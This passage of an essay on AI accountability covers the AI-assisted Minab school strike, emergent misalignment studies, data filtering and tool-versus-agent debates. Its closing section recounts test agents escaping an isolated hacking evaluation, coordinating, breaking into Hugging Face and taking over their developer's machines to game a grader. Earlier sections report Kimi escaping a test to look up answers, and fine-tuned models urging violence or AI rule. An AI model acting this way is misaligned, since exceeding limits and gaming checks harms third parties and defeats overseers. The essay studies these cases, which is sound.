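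Another way to reduce the danger is to rely less on warnings. William Odom, a White House official, objected in 1979 to a new option to launch missiles while under attack. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to support it. Wright made a similar case in 2015, when US war plans still contained such options. Supporters of the options feared that a surprise attack could destroy land-based missiles before the US could launch them. Wright replied that submarines would still carry more than 1,000 warheads, enough to deter an attack, so a president could wait until the warning had proved true or false.

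## Targeting software and the school strike in Minab, 2026

The US military already uses AI to help choose targets in conventional war. Its commanders say that a person makes the final decision, much as governments do about nuclear weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of a program called the Maven Smart System. US officials have told reporters that American missiles also hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab.

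*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

### From data to a decision

Project Maven began in 2017, when military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System grew out of it, with the data company Palantir as the main contractor. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes it as a decision-support system, one that organises information and makes suggestions for people to act on. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a fuller account. A strike on a newly spotted target goes roughly as follows.

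1. The system puts data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. By 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets.
3. Analysts confirm or reject the labels.
4. A user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
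5. The request goes up the chain of command, and a person orders the strike.
6. New images show the effects, and analysts record the damage in the same system.

The vision models are narrow systems, but Maven also includes a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir connects to it. Claude lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude also scans and summarises documents. In June, the US government stated in a lawsuit that it had used a second general-purpose model, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). There is no public evidence that either model handled the information about the school.

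Albergotti's sources say that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed site like the naval base in Minab would usually come from a list that CENTCOM has kept for decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and reviewers check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But a former defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists may enter a building in the database years in advance, and that nobody necessarily looks at the entry again until someone considers attacking it. If so, only the review just before a strike could catch a change in the building's use.

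### The outdated record

The school was once part of the Revolutionary Guards' naval base on the same block. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. According to a press report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), CENTCOM officers nevertheless created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

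Later reports suggest that people knew the data might be wrong. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. The sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. There may also have been a warning about the school itself, since a July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off.

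Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm who had called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that using old images is normal but "just the start" of the work. He called the attack a failure of basic targeting standards.

How much AI contributed is disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. Albergotti also cites a Reuters report that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed over-reliance on AI as a factor, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that investigation, but its headline goes well beyond the findings. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call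 in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight, because its sources had worked on the review, while many of Albergotti's described how targeting normally works. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. People failed to correct a record, the software passed it on, and other people trusted the result.

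### What the authorities have published

Within a week of the strike, according to Cohen, the first two stages of a routine damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the military had opened a formal investigation, and the investigating officer gave CENTCOM a report in April. The Pentagon had still published no findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike.

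By early July, the DIA had not begun the usual third stage of the assessment, a review of all the relevant intelligence. One US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years. CNN's other sources suspected damage control. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Trump, who had at first blamed Iran for the school strike, said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

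According to EconoTimes, a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. On the American side, however, everything known about the causes comes from leaks, and the full report could change that account considerably.

### How long the reviewers had

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This doesn't mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to look at the school, because several people can review different targets at once:

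time per target = number of reviewers on duty × length of the period ÷ number of targets

The table applies this to the opening day, to the 13,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 38 days, and to a possible future rate of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. Probasco reports that army leaders want firing units to choose or dismiss targets at that rate one day.

| Reviewers on duty | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 13,000 targets in 38 days | 1,000 targets in one hour |
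|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 14 hours | 12 minutes |

These are upper limits, since they assume that nobody takes a break and that each target needs only one reviewer. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each review a target, they split the time.

Nobody has published the number of reviewers. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users, but that figure covers the whole platform, and his written statement did not mention Minab (Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*). The closest evidence comes from exercises. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If CENTCOM had staffed the opening day like that exercise, each target could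 have had up to half an hour of review. But Stanley also said that Maven had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", so some steps evidently took far less time.

Measuring only the opening day also understates the time available to check targets, because the US chose when to start the war and the record of the school had been wrong for about a decade. If a careful check of a fixed target takes 30 minutes, which is a guess, twenty people working 25 hours each could have checked 1,000 targets in the week before the first missile. The tight coupling between a database entry and an attack in Minab was therefore largely a choice, whereas NORAD's officers had only minutes in 1980 because they had to assume that Soviet missiles might be on the way.

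### Whom each side holds responsible

In March, the Pentagon said publicly that it was still investigating and that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Speaking about AI in general, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop). By his account, responsibility lies with the military's own people, but the Pentagon has not yet said which of them.

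According to Albergotti, neither Palantir nor the military has given any sign of wanting to take people out of targeting decisions altogether. But people familiar with Palantir's plans said the company expected language models to become more important in Maven.

In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Those terms would probably not have ruled out Claude's use in the Minab strike, because a weapon is not fully autonomous if a person approves the target.

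Critics mostly blame the military as well, but for how it used the technology. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. He also thought that reviewers had too little time and that, because the software handles so much of the work, a design flaw in it could easily have outsized effects.

### Meaningful human control

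Feldstein's worry about review time was that it makes "meaningful human control" harder to ensure. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons and has no agreed legal definition. People who use it generally mean that whoever approves an attack must understand what the target is and what the evidence for it is, with enough time to check and enough authority to refuse. Clicking "approve" on a list is not enough. The standard resembles Matthias's condition for holding anyone responsible, which also requires knowledge and real alternatives. (A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is vaguer.)

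To control the strike in Minab, the person approving it would have needed to see how old the evidence was and be able to hold the target back until someone had looked at a recent image. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had both the warning and the authority to act on it but decided not to, so they had control and failed to exercise it. Reviewers further down may have been in a worse position. Albergotti notes that with outdated information and no newer photograph to compare, they would have had little reason to doubt the target. If the Pentagon eventually blames one of them, Elish's term "moral crumple zone" will fairly describe that reviewer's position.

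It could have helped if Maven had blocked any target with an expired record until a named person verified it again. The platform's warnings seem to have lacked automatic enforcement, as did Knight Capital's $2 million limit. A hard stop is a military disadvantage when the target is a missile launcher that can drive away, but with a building there is time to take a new photograph.

### Command responsibility

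Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for war crimes that subordinates commit. Broadly, a court must find that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine exists because commanders could otherwise avoid liability by not asking what their subordinates were doing.

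Command responsibility is hard to apply to the Minab strike because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and bypassing a warning for convenience looks like a breach of that duty. But a breach by the armed forces does not automatically make any individual a war criminal. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. An officer who sincerely believed that the school was a naval building would have a strong defence.

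The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings also approved the strikes, so a prosecutor would start with their own decisions and might not need the doctrine. The doctrine would fit better if a more senior officer knew that the staff were skipping checks and let them continue. In an earlier statement, a Human Rights Watch (2026) researcher asked for an investigation into whether those responsible "should have known that a school was there". This could be easier to establish than it was with paper files if the targeting software recorded who saw and who dismissed each alert. But the US does not accept the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, so any prosecution would probably depend on American military courts and on a report that the military has not released.

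### Intended and unintended deaths

Commanders used Maven to plan a strike meant to kill people at a naval base. If misuse means any use by someone who intends harm, every strike planned with Maven is misuse, including the lawful ones. The definition used by Shah and colleagues excludes these strikes because it requires use against the developer's intent, and Palantir supplies Maven for this purpose. The children's deaths fit the definition of an accident, since as far as anyone knows nobody intended them. But it would be strange to discuss the accident without also discussing the decision to bomb the block.

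Former officials told Newsweek that the military's AI systems had largely performed as programmed, so looking for a malfunction does not help much either. A program that ranks a building as a naval target because its record describes it as part of a naval base has processed its data correctly. If the program also displayed a warning that the record was old, and users ignored it, the traditional rule about machines would hold the users responsible. Whether a system should recommend a target whose record carries such a warning is a question about the specification, which the Pentagon and Palantir wrote together and the public can't read.

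None of this required AI. In 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. What AI may change is the number of such mistakes:

mistaken strikes = strikes × share of records that are wrong × share of wrong records that reviewers miss

Suppose that one record in 100 is wrong and reviewers miss one wrong record in five. Then 1,000 strikes would include two mistakes, and 13,000 would include 26. The number of mistakes stays the same if faster software only helps commanders get through the same target list sooner, but rises if the speed leads them to attack more places or check each one less. CSIS estimates that the US carried out ten times as many strikes on the opening day as it could have before Maven, and by July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly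 exhausted. This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the software increased the number of strikes as well as their pace.

The same technology could also lower the last term in the formula. Albergotti describes software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, which might well have detected the school's new walls and separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

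## Attempts to keep a general model to a narrow task

In the Maven Smart System, the vision models are limited to labeling images because they can do nothing else, while Claude is limited to its job by the instructions people give it and the particular data they connect it to.

The common argument assumes a system that works within a bounded domain. Knight Capital's trading program could lose $10 million a minute, but no instruction or mistake could have made it write a threatening letter. A general-purpose model might be able to do both, so someone has to restrict it to a domain by instructing it, training it further or removing some of its knowledge.

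### Instructions

The easiest method is to give the model an instruction before each conversation. A bank might tell its assistant to discuss only accounts and cards. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets businesses restrict the model in this way. This is enough for most customers, who only want to ask about those topics.

But the bank's instruction doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming. The model also processes the customer's messages and any documents it is given, and any of these may affect its response more than the instruction does. The assistant is therefore narrow only while it is controllable. If it stops following its instructions, it is a general-purpose model again, unlike a trading program, which can still only trade when it departs from its specification.

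### Further training

A developer can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on examples of the desired task. People expect this to change how the model does that task "and little else" (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They reported the results in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in Nature in January 2026. According to Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

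The team then asked both models questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time and the original model never did, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others suggested violence to make money quickly. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team selected for its main result. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the share was about 6%.

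Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise in two controls, in which Betley's team trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class. The educational version contained the same flaws, so they can't be the whole cause. The reason the request implied for writing insecure code also mattered.

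Betley's team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model also recommended violence, which nobody had asked it to do. This is a problem for the common argument. A defender of the argument could call the choice of training data an error. However, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the team discovered the effect by accident, so it was hardly foreseeable at the time. A developer who did the same today would have much less excuse, because the effect is now known.

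### How widely the effect occurs

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and also found it with many other kinds of training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) produced it even with harmless statements of taste.

| Training examples | Effect on unrelated questions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
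| Insecure code | Harmful answers | Betley and colleagues |
| Insecure code requested for a class | None | Betley and colleagues |
| Wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance | Harmful answers, more often than after insecure code | Wang and colleagues |
| Real coding tasks on which the model cheated to earn rewards | No broad effect, but more deception and sabotage of oversight | Wang and colleagues |
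| Natural data written by people | Harmful answers only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent | Wang and colleagues |
| Unpopular tastes in art, music and literature | Some harmful answers | Tan and colleagues |
| Popular tastes in the same subjects | None | Tan and colleagues |

The result for natural data is fairly reassuring, since most developers do not train on thousands of deliberately bad answers. The result for unpopular tastes is less reassuring, because a developer checking the training data for dangerous material would have no reason to remove examples that express a harmless taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

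The effect varies enormously between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight downloadable models on each of 13 data sets, then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour with questions from outside the subject of the training. They measured the change as:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. For example, if a model behaved deceptively in 60% of tests before training and 77% afterwards, the shift would be 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or 0.425.

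The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, shifted least, which may be a sign of progress. But although Gemma's average was only 0.079, its shift for deception was 0.425. The fine-tuning method also reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, which may explain its low average.

Insecure code had a surprisingly weak effect in this study. It increased discrimination, but its average rate across the eight models was 0.00 on Betley's original eight questions. By contrast, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code made answers to the same questions less aligned in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Those models are probably all larger than the eight in the other study, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship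 between size and susceptibility. The two teams also used different training settings, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the effect completely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick fix, but it depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about assuming that a fix is permanent.

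### Why narrow training spreads

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that language models can act like different "personas", which they learn from their training text. The researchers think that fine-tuning brings out one of these personas. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million recurring patterns and looked for those that became stronger after bad training. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models.

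That is good evidence of one cause, though there are probably others. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other patterns had become weaker, and that strengthening some of them restored good behaviour.

Tan and colleagues emphasise what the training examples imply about intent. They trained the model with an added instruction saying that it was malicious, then removed the instruction before testing. The model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects. They suggest that the instruction already accounts for the bad code, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The request for code for a class seems to work in the same way. This is the best evidence that narrow training can stay narrow, but some instructions still brought out broad misalignment in the finished models, and Tan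 and colleagues could not fully explain why.

Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training data. The closer the question, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness" across 12 combinations of model and data. A model that was only told to act evil showed no such pattern. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code also made it a much weaker cause of misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict which answers would go wrong afterwards.

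These explanations may be partly compatible, since a persona could describe what changes in the model while distance from the training data predicts where the change will show. But Li and colleagues also found that removing the internal pattern associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse, which is hard to explain if a single toxic persona is always responsible. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open. The work on distance may be the most useful to developers because it offers a way to check for problems before training starts.

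### Removing knowledge

A developer can also leave a dangerous subject out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology related to possible weapons. They trained several fairly small language models from scratch, with and without filtering out documents that contained suspicious terms. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training.

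The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests. On one version of the biology test, they did no better than chance. Their biology scores stayed low even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the missing subject. Other safeguards for models that anyone can download have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering hazardous information out of a model's training data did not stop the model from using such information when somebody supplied it. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no defence withstood every combination of attacks they tried. They point out that a person who can find the information could also read it without the model's help. Filtering may work less well for some kinds of model, since other researchers restored some of what the developers of Evo 2, a biological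 design tool, had left out of its training data.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried removing data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 400 times as large. It released the model in October 2026 and let anyone download it from November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of how well the model exploits real software flaws.

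| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack. The model picked up the skill from security material in its general training data and security tasks among its practice exercises. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

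Filtering probably worked so much better for O'Brien and colleagues for two reasons. They removed the material from the start of training, whereas Moonshot removed it from the later stages. They were also removing facts, which appear in particular documents, while Moonshot was trying to remove hacking ability, which is largely a skill. A programmer who can find a flaw to fix it can often exploit it too, much as MegaSyn could find poisons because it had learned to avoid them. If the second reason matters more, Moonshot could not have removed much more hacking ability without making the model worse at programming.

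Moonshot wanted only to avoid extending what freely available models could do in cyberattacks, not to make its model narrow. It may have met that goal, since by its own count a rival model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the test. But the released model could still exploit most of the flaws it was tested on.

### Tools and agents

A developer who can keep a model narrow may still have commercial reasons not to. People concerned with AI safety have debated since at least 2012 whether AI could remain a tool that advises people instead of acting for them.

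In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI". A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that even very capable AI could take this form, and that researchers worried about disobedient agents had neglected the possibility.

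A system can be a narrow agent, like Knight's trading program, or a general-purpose tool, like a chatbot that only answers questions.

Early chatbots fitted Karnofsky's description well, but by 2026 developers were routinely turning similar models into agents by connecting them to software that carries out their commands. For most of its published tests, Moonshot ran Kimi inside Claude Code, a coding-agent program made by its competitor Anthropic. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, so a developer can turn one into the other without retraining the model. Keeping AI as a tool also doesn't ensure that anyone checks its advice. Maven, which is a tool by his definition because a person orders each strike, reportedly recommended the school site in Minab.

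The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. His economic argument was that people are slow. If a job has 200 steps, and each step takes an AI system five seconds to do and a person one minute to approve, the system would finish in 17 minutes by itself and in 3.6 hours with approval. He also argued that acting makes a system more capable, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more effort.

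The agents of 2026 largely support his view. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro across hundreds of kinds of work with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempting tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In one long run, it worked through 167 assignments to improve a simulation of a walking human body and corrected 36 errors in the shoulder-muscle calculations. Its hacking ability rose steadily during the same training. Training a model to be a better agent can therefore also make it less narrow, by giving it skills its developer did not set out to teach.

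Gwern's argument is weaker where people care more about control than speed. Governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and a bank can refuse to let an agent move money. But a company that insists on approving every step may lose customers to one that does not, so giving agents more autonomy is a structural risk as well as a design choice.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, budget and deadline. One service might design a component while another tested it. Together they could do almost anything, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing broad, long-term goals. Drexler allowed for agents with bounded tasks, but he thought a single all-purpose agent would offer little that the services could not.

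Companies in 2026 often give one general-purpose model many jobs under different instructions, whereas Drexler mostly pictured separate systems developed for separate tasks. He was right that much of the work AI does would consist of bounded assignments, and AI agents also call on specialised programs, including biological design tools. Using one model is cheaper than building a new system for each job, but the instructions limit the model's assignment without limiting what it can do. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also supposed to be taking a test.

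The most recent of these proposals is for a system that would have no goals and take no actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would form theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, with both expressing how uncertain they were. Bengio and his co-authors worry that training AI to imitate and please people can give it unwanted drives, such as self-preservation. The toxic persona gives this worry some support, since it seems to draw on something GPT-4o had learned before the bad fine-tuning.

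The leading commercial agents of 2026 do not work this way, so they are little evidence of whether a Scientist AI could match them. A Scientist AI would also share a weakness with Karnofsky's tool, because somebody could connect its answers to software that acts on them. A malicious user could also misuse the answers directly.

Bengio and his co-authors also suggest using a Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and the agent could not proceed if that chance was above a set threshold. This partly meets Gwern's economic objection, because no person has to approve each step. But the threshold would have to be very low for agents that act often:

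expected harmful actions ≤ number of permitted actions × threshold

With a threshold of one in 10,000, a million permitted actions could include up to 100 harmful ones on average, even if every estimate was accurate.

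## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could break into software. The AI agents in the test were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack, and OpenAI learned of it a week after it ended.

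The two fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare METR's report.

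### The test and the attack

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. According to METR, the instructions restricted agents to the specified flaw and included the claim that any other approach would fail the test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

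Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into with the specified flaw, which they had not intended. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

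(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could read it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave one another assignments. Some became recruiters and persuaded agents whose computing budgets were nearly used up to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing.

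The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in. They got into dozens of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company cut off their access on 13 July and said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

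The agents then turned to OpenAI's own computers, and by 19 July they had full administrator control of a group of machines used for research. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. OpenAI connected the tests to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced the link the next day. It says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

### What the agents were after

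The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked, and only secondarily to find answers.

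OpenAI's account puts more weight than METR's on the agents looking for answers. OpenAI (2026) first described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, and in August it still listed looking up solutions as a primary cause, though it agreed that worries about the grader kept many agents going. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents already had the hidden data and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

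OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained the data. The agents could have submitted it on the first day and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another paused before running code on the company's systems. When a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the second agent took this as authorisation and continued. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

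METR was not fully independent. OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate, which excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own machines, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR could not run the main model, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the records. It warns that this may have made the agents look better behaved or better organised than they were. In the comments on the report's LessWrong post, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader asked for the kind of access the NTSB has after a crash. Still, OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700 agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and it had no obvious reason to accept a number that was too high.

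### Neither misuse nor a breakdown

The written instructions limited the agents to one flaw, but their training may have taught them something else. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. The agents disobeyed their instructions to get a passing score, which training had rewarded.

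Nobody wanted the harm, so the break-in was not misuse. *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, by the law firm Foley Hoag, asks whether laws written for human attackers are adequate for AI that acts on its own. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, says the same actions would probably have broken the main US hacking law if a person had carried them out. It also asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do such harm should be a crime.

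The attack was an accident in the broad sense that nobody intended it, but it was unlike the accident at Knight Capital, where a technician missed a server and the program then ran its old code as written. OpenAI's test also had faults, including the impossible tasks and flaws in another company's software, but these would have done little harm if the agents had given up on tasks they couldn't solve.

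The common argument's first premise, that a system does only what people have told it to do within a bounded domain, is false here. OpenAI set a bounded task and ruled out most ways of doing it, but the agents used some of those ways anyway. As KQED put it, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI's instructions did not determine how the agents would pursue the task, whereas Knight's code specified both what the program should achieve and how.

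The argument concerns only controllable narrow systems, and these agents were neither controllable nor narrow, so the break-in doesn't count against the argument as applied to a program like MegaSyn. But the argument doesn't cover a general-purpose agent just because its job is narrow, and more and more bounded jobs now go to such agents.

The second step, that the system has no aims of its own, is harder to judge. OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing the test. However, OpenAI reports that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting information and access for the group, which no person had asked them to do.

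OpenAI made mistakes, so this case could still fit the argument's conclusion that every harm traces to a human purpose or a human error. Those mistakes explain why the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but they don't explain why the agents chose to do it.

OpenAI could have prevented the harm as developer, deployer and operator of the agents. In *Benavides*, the jury had to divide the blame between a carmaker and a driver who had dropped his phone. Hugging Face had no comparable part in OpenAI's test, since it had not bought the agents, read a manual for them or agreed to any risk. The dispute is therefore about what OpenAI should have foreseen and how careful it was, and much less about which party should pay.

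### Unpredictable in detail, foreseeable in kind

A farmer who leaves a gate open beside a road can foresee that a cow may wander out and cause a crash, even though he cannot predict which cow or which car will be involved. That risk is enough reason to shut the gate.

How foreseeable a harm seems depends on how specifically one describes it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines the choice of description in negligence cases about autonomous agents. Nobody could have foreseen that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that OpenAI had never installed. It was foreseeable that AI might hurt somebody, but a developer can't act on a description that vague. A description between these two is that agents given impossible hacking tasks will look for ways out of the test and may break into other people's computers.

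That seems the fairest description for judging OpenAI, because it is specific enough to suggest precautions. OpenAI could have isolated the test more thoroughly, monitored the agents and given someone clear authority to stop them, all without knowing which company the agents would attack.

How much blame OpenAI deserves depends mostly on whether it could have foreseen this kind of event. If it could have, and only the details were unpredictable, it has an excuse for not blocking the particular route the agents took, but not for failing to take general precautions. If it couldn't have, it had no reason to take those precautions, and the case would come close to a responsibility gap.

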